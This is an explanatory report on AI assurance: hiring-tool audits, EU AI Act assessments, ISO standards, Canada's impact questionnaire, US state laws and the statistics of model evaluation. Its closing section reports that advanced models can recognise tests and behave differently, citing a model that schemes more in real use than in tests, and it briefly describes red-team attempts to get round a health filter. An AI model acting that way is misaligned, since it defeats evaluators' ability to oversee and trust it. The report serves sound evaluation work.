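In September 2026, CDT concluded in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that the law appeared too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Contrary to the city's hopes, some employers stopped using the tools altogether, as Columbia News Service reports in *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. This protects applicants from biased tools, but leaves the screening to recruiters, whose own bias nobody is required to measure.

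### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further than New York's law because it requires the provider of a high-risk system to show that the system meets legal requirements before selling it. In most cases, Article 43 lets the provider do this through "internal control", in which it checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the requirements, with no outside body involved. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) contrasts this with AI in regulated products, which may have to go through third-party procedures under the laws for those products.

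| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Stand-alone biometric systems | The provider if it fully applies harmonised standards, otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI embedded in regulated products | Whoever the product's own safety law specifies, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

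The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The amendment was in force by the end of July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A vendor selling the hiring tool in Europe therefore has another year before it must complete an assessment, and nobody yet knows how strictly providers will assess themselves. Some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights in a separate, more open-ended exercise.

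CDEI argued in 2021 that self-assessment under the act as originally proposed would be closer to risk assurance than to compliance assurance, because providers would have to judge for themselves whether accuracy was "appropriate" or data "sufficiently representative" (*The European Commission’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, now on the blog of CDEI's successor, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit). The final act uses both phrases.

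The hiring tool's vendor could call an accuracy of 85% appropriate, while a stricter assessor could object that rejecting every applicant would be 80% accurate. The act gives no figure, so both readings would be consistent with it. CDEI also feared that vague requirements combined with heavy penalties would hurt small firms most, because they have fewer resources to work out what the law requires.

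Technical standards are supposed to fill the gap. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its Official Journal. If a provider follows one, the law presumes that its system meets the corresponding requirements. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The first of these standards came out that month, and the rest were still in development. Their lateness was one reason for the postponement.

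### Certifying the organisation or the product

The standard published in October covers quality management, so it sets requirements for how a provider runs its organisation rather than for how accurate or fair its system must be. Buyers easily confuse the two kinds of requirement, especially when they see a certificate.

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for AI, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its use or development of AI. A certifier that audits the hiring tool's vendor against ISO/IEC 42001 examines how the vendor works, and the certificate belongs to the vendor rather than to the tool. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, such as the competence of their auditors. An accreditation body can use it to decide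 whether a certifier is fit to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

A vendor could therefore hold a valid certificate from a well-qualified certifier and still sell a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5. To certify the tool itself, someone would have to test a named version against performance requirements. *Going pro?*, a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT, cites a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools already need a certificate before they reach the market.

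Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. Several criticised ISO/IEC 42001 for assessing whether a process exists but not how good it is. One auditor said that a company could satisfy some of its criteria with either a tiny or an enormous effort, and that a standard isn't much use "if I could build a Walmart between the two". Others said it was too general for two assurance providers in the same industry to apply it in the same way.

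Certifying the organisation is still useful because vendors update software often, and a certificate for version 3 gives the employer no information about version 4. If the employer knows how the vendor tests each new version, it can at least judge whether anyone is likely to notice a fault. It should ask for the results of those tests as well as the certificate.

### When passing becomes the aim

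Once a criterion has consequences, people work towards it. The vendor of the hiring tool needs three more women among those selected to reach a ratio of 0.8. It could fix whatever makes the software mark women down or adjust the scores of three borderline applicants, and either would produce a pass. An auditor who wants to please the vendor could also try several periods and report the most flattering one, which researchers call "discrimination-hacking". Gerchick and colleagues came across an auditor that awarded passes even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and they found no published audit in which it had failed anything.

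Clients can make this harder by fixing the period in advance and letting the auditor add a second measure that the vendor hasn't seen. This makes the audit somewhat less predictable, and a vendor can fairly complain if it fails a test that nobody told it about. A surprise measure therefore works better as a reason to ask further questions than as part of the verdict.

Burnat and Davidson offer a more general explanation of why paperwork can accumulate while harm continues. In their mathematical model, a vendor chooses how open its system will be to inspection and how much effort to put into reducing harm. A buyer then decides whether to adopt the system and how closely to monitor it. Buyers adopt only if openness reaches a fixed minimum, such as a certification requirement. The vendor's expected penalty is

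penalty × probability of harm × (probability of evidence + exposure to independent audits)

Evidence is more likely to emerge when the vendor is more open and the buyer monitors more. Openness beyond the minimum costs the vendor money and makes a penalty more likely, but wins no extra sales, so the vendor stops at the minimum. It then reduces harm only as far as the expected penalty makes worthwhile. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when the vendor meets the visible requirement but reduces harm less than would be best for society.

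Switching costs make this worse, because a buyer that has built its work around one vendor cannot credibly threaten to leave. Evidence of harm is then less useful to the buyer, so it monitors less. In Burnat and Davidson's example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and eliminating the harm would be best for society.

| Setting | Switching cost | Exposure to independent audits | Probability of harm |
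|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer locked in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 37% |
| Switching made easier | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The audit accounts for most of the reduction in harm in the last row. Under Burnat and Davidson's formulas, exposure of about 0.42 would be enough to eliminate the harm in this example, no matter how hard it was to switch.

Burnat and Davidson's numbers are illustrative and not fitted to any real market. Their model assumes a single vendor, a single kind of harm, a one-off decision and a level of risk that everybody knows. The conclusion that vendors stop at the minimum also depends on buyers giving no credit for anything above it. If some employers paid more for a tool that outsiders could inspect thoroughly, a vendor might go further. The model also assumes that independent auditors really are independent, and Burnat and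 Davidson warn that an auditor who has grown too close to the vendor adds little.

Hiring looks like a bad case under this model because applicants bear most of the harm, so an employer has little reason to monitor the tool even if it could easily switch. New York's experience is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it, since some employers may not have heard of the law. Formal requirements still help in the model, because raising the minimum makes evidence easier to obtain, which leads the vendor to reduce harm somewhat more.

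### Do standards help or constrain?

The practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed largely agreed that their field needs common standards, but on little else. Supporters said that with a clear standard, the auditor knows what to look for and the client knows what to provide. A standard also protects the auditor's independence, because a client who dislikes the result has to dispute a published rule rather than one person's opinion. Two products tested against the same standard are also easier to compare.

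Others found that standards narrowed the work. One practitioner objected that New York's law measures bias with a single metric and ignores whether a tool is accurate. The law also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, partly because of industry lobbying. Some interviewees would accept an imperfect standard because it gets companies used to outside scrutiny. Others feared that even briefly using a bad standard would turn assurance into a ritual and discredit the profession. People from several organisations suggested that their own organisation should write the standards.

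Fifteen interviews can't show how common each view is, and many of the interviewees would gain from greater demand for assurance. One interviewee proposed templates as a compromise for familiar uses such as hiring and content moderation, where people already understand the main concerns. A hiring template could require the impact ratio at the employer's real cut-off, an accuracy figure and a count of missing records, and let the auditor add other measures.

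New York's experience gives some support to starting with an imperfect standard. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the defects in 116 audits only because the law had made employers publish comparable figures. They recommend that future laws require employers to file each audit with the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep old ones available. That would save researchers hundreds of hours of searching. But a filing requirement would miss employers that have quietly decided the law doesn't apply to their software, unless the agency also had the power to ask which tools employers use and how much weight they give the scores.

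## Assessing impacts that cannot be listed in advance

A template for hiring audits can require an impact ratio and a count of missing records, but it will not detect good candidates who stop applying because software screens the résumés, since they do not appear in the hiring data. Someone has to look for harms like this without a list, and the trade union representative in the hiring example wants an impact assessment for that purpose.

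Governments that require impact assessments tend to give the assessor a questionnaire. This helps first-time assessors, but it also lets them fill in every box without finding anything out. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European non-profit ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to settle for a simple checklist "inherently dangerous".

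### The steps, applied to the hiring tool

Suppose the employer's board agrees to an assessment before it signs the contract. The assessor first describes how the tool will be used: which jobs it will screen for, what cut-off applies, who sees the scores and what happens to applicants who score below the cut-off. She also describes the alternatives, such as hiring another recruiter, shortening the application form or offering paid trial shifts. *Impact Matters! An Audit Method to Evaluate AI Projects* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) includes such a comparison in the criteria for AI in the public interest: a system's owners should argue publicly why it outperforms the alternatives. If the assessment starts after the employer has paid for a three-year licence, the assessor is unlikely to recommend hiring another recruiter instead.

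Next she works out whom the tool could affect. "Applicants" is too broad a category, because the tool may treat people who took a year off through illness differently from those who did not. People who write their résumés on a phone or in a second language may also fare worse. The list should also include recruiters, who will lose some discretion, and people who decide not to apply. If it includes only people the vendor's salespeople had already mentioned, she probably hasn't looked hard enough.

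Then she works with these people to look for harms. She might ask applicants to talk through their last job application, show recruiters a low score and watch what they do with it, and visit a job centre to meet people who have given up on online forms. She should pay them for their time and talk to them while the employer can still decide not to use the system.

It is hard to know when to stop interviewing, but a common approach in interview research is to continue until new interviews add little. If the first ten interviews turn up 14 possible harms, the next ten add five and the ten after that add one, the assessor has probably heard most of what these groups can tell her. She still knows nothing from these interviews about groups she didn't visit. The best sign of a serious effort at this step is a record of what people objected to and what the employer did about each objection, including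 the ones it rejected.

The assessor next judges severity and likelihood. Severity depends on how bad the harm is for one person, how many people it reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose 5,000 people apply each year and 150 of them have a gap in their résumés because of illness. Recruiters reading by hand invited 60 of the 150 to interview. When the assessor runs the same applications through the tool, it selects 33 of the 150. For people with a gap, the chance of an interview falls from 40% to 22%. An average over all applicants would make this harm look minor, because the 27 lost interviews equal only about half of one percent of 5,000.

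She has no comparable figure for people who never apply. She could report that several people at the job centre said they would not bother applying, and that this is too little evidence for an estimate. Entering "low likelihood" because nobody has measured the harm would be a mistake, but an easy one to make when the form has no box for "unknown".

The findings then go to someone who can change or reject the plan, in this case the board. It might have recruiters read every résumé with a gap, limit the tool to jobs with thousands of applicants, or decline to buy it. ECNL insists that an assessment must inform the decision to deploy rather than justify it afterwards. If no plausible finding could stop the purchase, the assessment only describes the tool's impacts, so it helps if the board writes down in advance what finding would lead it to refuse. Auditors fix their criteria before seeing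 the results for the same reason.

After the decision, the employer should publish the harms found, the options it rejected and its reasons, because applicants and the union can only correct a report they can read. It can withhold details that would help someone cheat the tool, but a summary with only favourable findings will convince few people.

Finally, the assessor carries out an impact evaluation after deployment, which has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the tool. Suppose the employer introduces the tool at half of its warehouses. Beforehand, people over 50 made up 18% of new staff everywhere. A year later the figure is 12% at the warehouses with the tool and 16% at the others, where recruiters still read every application themselves. The share fell by six percentage points with the tool and by two without it, so the best estimate of the tool's effect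 is a drop of four points. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all six to the tool.

That estimate assumes that both groups of warehouses would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is easier to believe if the employer chose at random which warehouses got it first. The estimate may also rest on few people, since four percentage points of 300 new staff is 12. The assessor should repeat some of the open interviews too, because an evaluation that measures only the harms predicted earlier will miss any others.

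### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they automate administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, describes a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
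|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| All risk areas | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| All mitigation areas | 41 | 77 |

The risk points add up to a raw impact score. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, places the project in one of four impact levels. Level I covers scores up to 25%, where the Secretariat expects hardly any impact. Level II (moderate) runs up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) covers scores above 75%.

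Some of the safeguards the government requires become stricter as the level rises, including the type of peer review and how far humans must take part in decisions.

A department might, for example, want software to sort applications for a disability benefit. If its risk answers add up to 90 points, which is 53% of the maximum, the project falls in Level III. To qualify for the deduction, the department needs at least 80% of the 77 available mitigation points, which rounds up to 62.

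| Case | Raw score | Mitigation score | Score after any deduction | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just short of the deduction | 90 | 61 | 90 | 53% | III |
| One more mitigation point | 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II |
| Short of the deduction, but unanswerable questions cost six risk points | 84 | 61 | 84 | 50% | II |

One mitigation point moves the project down a level. The deduction is all or nothing, so a department with 61 points gets no deduction, the same as a department with none. The deduction also changes a project's level only if its raw score is near the bottom of that level. A project with a raw score between about 51% and 59% can fall from Level III to II, and one between about 76% and 88% can fall from Level IV to III. Above about 88%, a project stays in Level IV whatever safeguards it has.

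The last row of the table follows from the Secretariat's instruction that departments select the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. An unknown risk is therefore scored as if it were the lowest risk. This is partly excusable when departments first complete the questionnaire, at the start of the design phase, because many answers don't yet exist. But they must complete it again before the system goes into production, and a team that still doesn't know by then how its system affects disabled applicants should get a higher score for it.

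Consultation has little effect on the score. A department could score zero on all four consultation questions, earn the other 67 mitigation points and still get the full deduction. Other rules require it to consult its lawyers, but they work for the government, so this doesn't amount to consulting applicants for the benefit.

The Canadian process has several strengths. Departments must publish the final results, review them on a schedule and update them when the system changes. The Secretariat admits that people can't fully anticipate the risks of automated decisions during development, and recommends that a team with several kinds of expertise fill in the questionnaire. After adopting the safeguards for its level, a department must complete a new assessment before it can count them towards a lower level.

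### What a score leaves out

According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Secretariat decides how many points each answer is worth by judging how significant the question is compared with the others. The use of personal data, for example, adds points. This method is reasonable, but the score looks more like a measurement than it is. Questions about data can contribute up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52, and a minister who reads "Level II" will not see that the Secretariat chose those weights.

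Adding points also lets mild answers dilute a serious one. Suppose an assessor rates a system's effect on eight rights from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), and gives 4 to discrimination and 1 to each of the rest. The average is 11 divided by 8, or about 1.4, which looks low. But the system's low impact on freedom of assembly does not help an applicant who loses a benefit because of her disability.

Mantelero (2026), a specialist in fundamental rights assessment, avoids this in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, which sets out a method for EU-funded researchers. The method starts with planning, scoping and risk identification, followed by risk analysis and management. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that it rates likelihood and severity for each right on four levels, with no numeric scores and no averaging across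 rights. A very high risk of discrimination therefore stays visible. However, nobody can rank 200 projects by a single number, and two assessors may still disagree about whether a risk is "medium" or "high".

A government with hundreds of systems and few reviewers needs some way to decide which to look at first. Canada's score is defensible for this purpose, and much better than letting each department decide whether its own project deserves attention. It is misused when officials treat a low level as the assessment's conclusion. A harm that nobody has thought of can't raise the score, because no question covers it. A low score is therefore weakest as evidence about unforeseen harms, which an open inquiry exists to investigate.

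### Who decides what counts as an impact

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) make a more basic criticism, which applies to ratings in words as well as to scores. They distinguish the harm a person suffers from the "impact" an institution records. An impact is a stand-in for harm, built so that a regulator or company can act on it. People with influence over the assessment decide which stand-ins to use, and there may be nobody accountable for a harm without one.

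Suppose the applicant with the gap in her résumé spends three evenings on an application, hears nothing and concludes that her illness has ended her working life. Assessors might record this on the form as a moderate effect on economic interests. If the employer then sends rejection emails faster, the rating will improve but she will be no better off. Metcalf and colleagues therefore want affected people to help define the impacts, as well as comment on a list that others have drawn up.

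One reply is that accountability needs measurable stand-ins for harms. No court can order an employer to fix a feeling of hopelessness, but it can order the employer to invite people with gaps in their work history at a similar rate to other applicants. Metcalf and colleagues accept this, but object to stand-ins that no longer reflect the harms. A harder problem is that affected people disagree. Older applicants may want the tool to give experience more weight, while people who spent years caring for children may want it to give less. Participation makes the employer aware of this conflict, but the employer still has to settle it.

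### The environmental model and the company's lawyers

The best-known proposal for algorithmic impact assessments came from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) drew on environmental law and on privacy and human rights assessment. Public agencies were buying systems that people outside government often didn't know existed, so Reisman and colleagues wanted each agency to disclose its systems, assess them, take public comments, give outside researchers continuing access and provide a way to challenge the results.

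The proposal shares the main strength of its environmental model, which is that the agency has to assess effects before it acts and outsiders get a document they can challenge. If an agency writes that its software has no effect on disabled people, a disability group can respond with cases that show it does.

Algorithmic impact assessment also shares a weakness with the environmental assessment it is modelled on, since an American agency that has disclosed the damage a road will do may still build it. The two also differ in ways that make regular reassessment more important for software than for dams, though the comparison remains useful. An ecologist can survey a river before a dam is built, but few employers have surveyed their own recruiters' prejudices, so they have no baseline to compare hiring software against. The vendor may also change the software a month after the assessment, while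 a dam stays in place. Private companies pose a further difficulty because they don't owe the public the openness that people can demand of a government agency.

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, considers private companies, which know how they built a system, what they tested and which designs they rejected. Regulators mostly lack this knowledge, so any assessment law will depend on companies' cooperation and leave them a good deal of discretion. Selbst separates two goals for such a law: to make companies think about harm early and reduce it, and to produce documents from which policymakers can learn.

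Selbst expects the first goal to be difficult, because companies want profit and fear liability. A company's lawyers may not want a written record that it knew its tool rejected people with gaps. Selbst considers the second goal more promising because it doesn't need full compliance. If 50 vendors file assessments and none mentions applicants who give up, the regulator learns that the industry overlooks them. Selbst also hopes that engineers will come to see this documentation as a normal part of good work, so that it needs less enforcement over time.

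That hope may be too optimistic. Regulators who read documents that lawyers have cleaned up could get the impression that companies considered everything and found little. Under New York's hiring law, employers decided for themselves whether they were covered, and few published anything. This suggests that some companies will avoid producing an assessment at all. As a compromise, companies could send the full assessment to a regulator and publish a shorter version. This would protect trade secrets and might encourage candour, though a company that fears the regulator more than bad publicity would be no more candid.

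### Requirements in Europe, in the ISO standard and in the American states

The EU's AI Act requires some deployers (organisations that use AI systems) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. This is separate from the provider's conformity assessment. The amended Article 27, *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, as reproduced on an unofficial site, covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

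A city council that bought the hiring tool would therefore have to assess it, but a private warehouse company would not, even though the act treats recruitment software as high-risk.

The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It must also send the results to a market surveillance authority. Unlike the steps above, Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to consider alternatives, talk to anyone affected, publish the assessment or refuse a system whose risks turn out to be severe. A recital, which explains the law without adding duties, suggests involving stakeholders, and *Proposing PaFRIA* offers a participatory process for doing so.

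National governments may be able to fill some of these gaps. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public bodies and that member states can demand more.

On 16 November 2026 the AI Office, the Commission body that helps to enforce the act, published a draft questionnaire. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, comments are open until 15 January 2027, volunteers will try the questionnaire on their own systems, and the duty applies from 2 December 2027. Deployers probably need the help. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, found in interviews with providers, deployers and experts that many people who work with high-risk AI don't know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically.

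Article 27 lets a deployer refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of writing them again. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomes the survival of the rights assessment in this year's amendments in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), but fears that cross-references could narrow it to data protection. For the hiring tool, a data protection assessment might establish that the council stores résumés securely and has a lawful reason to read them, but someone would still have to check whether people with gaps in their résumés get interviews.

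ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), an international standard, is broader than Article 27 but voluntary. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should be responsible, and how to document a system's foreseeable benefits, harms and misuse for individuals, groups and society. Companies cannot be certified against it because it contains guidance rather than requirements. However, a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, should have some process for impact assessment, and 42005 describes what a good one might include. A buyer can ask to see the company's most recent assessment.

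Colorado came close to requiring much more of private companies. A law it passed in 2024 would have obliged them to assess the impact of high-risk systems and to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops both duties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains.

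The new law, SB 26-189, gives rights to individuals instead. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an employer must tell people if it uses software that materially influences a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the employer has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language. The person can then have false data corrected and ask for human review. The state's attorney general enforces the law, but until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

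These rights would help an applicant whose résumé the tool misread, but not someone who never applied, because she has no decision to appeal. An applicant who learns why the tool rejected him still can't see that it selects people with the same gap far less often than recruiters did. A properly done impact assessment could have found both problems.

The new duties begin on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay them. Draft rules from 6 October kept the January date. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for a grace period of at least a year after the final rules. The attorney general's department had offered only to focus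 on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's but cover fewer tools. They apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They do not cover a hiring tool if the recruiter understands its score, considers it alongside other information and has the authority to overrule it. Colorado covers the same tool if its score has more than a trivial influence on the outcome. California's privacy regulations also require written risk assessments for some uses of personal data, so California, rather than Colorado, is the state to watch for duties to assess risk.

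| Instrument | Who must assess | Who receives the assessment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions | The public | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance | A market surveillance authority | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
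| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Whomever the organisation chooses | Published in 2025 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Companies using high-risk systems | Nobody, since it never took effect | Repealed |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Nobody | Nobody, though people get notices and explanations | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

### Do assessments reduce harm?

All of these instruments rest on the belief that organisations which look for harm will cause less of it. That is plausible, but there is very little evidence for it. Kim and colleagues observe that most approaches to evaluating AI lack empirical support for their usability or effectiveness. Their own trial is one of the more careful attempts to provide that support.

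Their framework is broader than an impact assessment and puts outsiders in charge, but it relies on similar inquiry. It contains a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for everyone from managers to affected communities, a rubric of good practice and a template for the report. The researchers applied it to software that tags business documents at a large private company and to a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance.

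The framework worked in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system, which Kim and colleagues took as early evidence that it is sound and usable. They also learned that assessors need room to adapt it and that timing matters. But the framework's designers ran both pilots, and the six experts could only say whether it seemed useful. Kim and colleagues say it would take larger and longer studies to show that a better process leads to better outcomes.

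Züger and colleagues developed their Impact-AI method with non-governmental organisations, for projects that claim to use AI "for good". After a project is deployed, outsiders interview its staff about how they govern it, how they expect it to achieve its aims, what model and data they use, and what social, environmental and economic effects the project has. The outsiders then rate the answers against a catalogue of criteria, so that others can debate the result. Züger and colleagues call this an audit, although its timing and subject are closer to those of an impact evaluation.

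The method suits projects whose good intentions are vague, because the interviewers make staff spell out the intended benefit and how it should come about. Its main weakness as a measure of impact is that it relies on interviews, and a project leader may sincerely believe that a tool helps people it has never reached. Interviews with one project's staff also cannot show whether projects do less harm after an audit. Züger and colleagues themselves list the method's impact as one of the controversies around it.

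To settle whether assessments reduce harm, researchers would need to compare assessed systems with similar unassessed ones and measure what happened to the people affected by each. Colorado's 2024 law would have created such a comparison with neighbouring states. Article 27 may create another, because from December 2027 a city council must assess the hiring tool before using it, while the warehouse company need not. Researchers who want to use that difference should start recording who gets interviews at both kinds of employer well before the duty begins, and they will have to account for differences between the people who apply to councils and to warehouses.

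## What model evaluations and red teaming can establish

A council can count who gets interviews, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot follow everyone the model will affect. Suppose the vendor rebuilds the hiring tool on a large language model and adds résumé summaries for recruiters. The model's developer also sells the model to thousands of other businesses and may never hear how they use it. Before release, the developer can test only the model and its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments of advanced AI up to December 2025 consisted mostly of such tests, with comparatively little attention to how companies manage risk.

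### How testers evaluate a model

Suppose the vendor wants to know how well the model can identify whether a résumé meets a job's stated requirements. The steps below draw on *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

1. Choose the property. The testers write down why they are testing and exactly what they will measure. "Meets the stated requirements" is narrower than "would be good at the job", and the result will support claims only about the narrower property.
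2. Build the tasks. They collect 500 résumés and ask experienced recruiters to agree on the right answer for each. They could use a public benchmark instead, but the model may have seen its questions during training.
3. Run the model. They fix its instructions, its tools and how much reasoning it does, and record whether its safeguards are on. Clumsy instructions can hide an ability, so they try several versions first. They might explore with five résumés, tune the instructions on 375 and keep the remaining 120 for the final score. Testers who tune and score on the same examples make one of the most common and serious mistakes, because the instructions may suit only those examples.
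4. Score the answers. A simple program can compare yes-or-no answers with the recruiters' answers. For longer responses, testers often use another language model as the grader, and should check a sample of its grades against people's.
5. Interpret the score. If the model gets 96 of the 120 right, it scores 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 87%. A rival that scores 84% may be no better.

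Testers also decide whether success means solving a task on the first attempt or at least once in several. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The 20% rate is relevant to a recruiter who reads only the model's first answer, and the 89% rate to assessing the risk from a hacker who can keep trying.

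Testers need to read some of the model's responses in full before trusting any score, because the model may have found the answers online or failed because it misunderstood the required format. The network also warns that automated scoring draws testers towards properties that a machine can grade, and suggests using it as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, likewise says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

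### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Evaluators distinguish between what a model can do (its capability), what it tends to do (its propensity), and whether its safeguards stop people from misusing it. Suppose the vendor worries that the model will guess at applicants' health. In a capability test, the testers ask the model which applicants have been ill and compare its guesses with the truth. In a propensity test, they ask for ordinary summaries and count how many mention illness. In a safeguard test, a tester poses as a recruiter and tries to get round the filter that blocks questions about health.

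Tests of capability, propensity and safeguards need different conditions. To measure capability, testers want the model's best performance and may turn off its safeguards. To measure propensity, they should give the model the instructions it will get in normal use, because coaxing could change the behaviour they want to observe. To test safeguards, they need the configuration customers will get and someone who tries hard to get past the safeguards.

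A good result on one kind of test doesn't imply a good result on another. A model may be able to guess at illnesses but never do so unprompted, and one that refuses to guess may still be able to, so someone may find a way to make it. The most reassuring result is that the model can't do the harmful thing in a thorough capability test, since propensity and safeguards then matter much less. But that result may not hold for the next version of the model, or for the current one if it is given new tools.

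### From a score to a verdict

To turn an evaluation into an audit, someone has to set a threshold beforehand, argue that the test represents real use and check who ran it.

Before anyone sees the results, the employer and the vendor of the hiring tool should agree on a limit, such as no more than one summary in 1,000 mentioning an applicant's health. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which testers write down their experiments, draft the report and get both approved before they start work on the model.

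AI developers' safety frameworks specify which findings will trigger stronger safeguards, but they seldom set explicit numerical limits on risk like those in aviation or nuclear power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The AI company xAI does set thresholds for scores on public benchmarks of dangerous abilities. But a benchmark score is not a probability of harm, so somebody still has to explain how the score relates to that probability.

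A capability threshold can be useful even when it is unclear whether a model has crossed it. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models as a precaution because they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold.

### What a clean result means

Suppose the testers ask for 300 summaries and none mentions health. If the model fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)^300. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

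(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. If users request a million summaries a day, the model could fail up to about 10,000 times a day, although the actual number may be zero.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day this allows, at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
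| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Establishing the agreed limit of one failure in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 clean trials. A test of 300 is too small, because a model that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would still have a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure.

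The trials also have to be independent. If the testers request ten summaries of each of 30 résumés, they have 300 results. But if the model treats a given résumé the same way every time, they have learned no more than from 30 trials, and the limit rises to 9.5%. Similarly, if the grader catches only 60% of the summaries that mention health, 300 apparently clean results are consistent with a true failure rate of about 1.7%.

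### Does the result hold in real use?

The calculation applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose the testers used only short English résumés, while 2% of real requests involve long résumés in other languages, and the model mentions health in 10% of those summaries. The model would then fail 2,000 times a day on these requests, and the testers would not find the failures by running more trials on short English résumés.

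*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that today's most advanced models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. Running more trials can't fix this, because it only measures behaviour in tests more precisely.

How much this weakens a conclusion depends on what is being claimed. A model that does something harmful in a test can still do it under those conditions. A claim about how often it does so in real use becomes less certain, and a claim that the rate stays below a limit could be wrong. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests, which looks safe against a limit of 10%. But if it schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use, the true rate is 25%.

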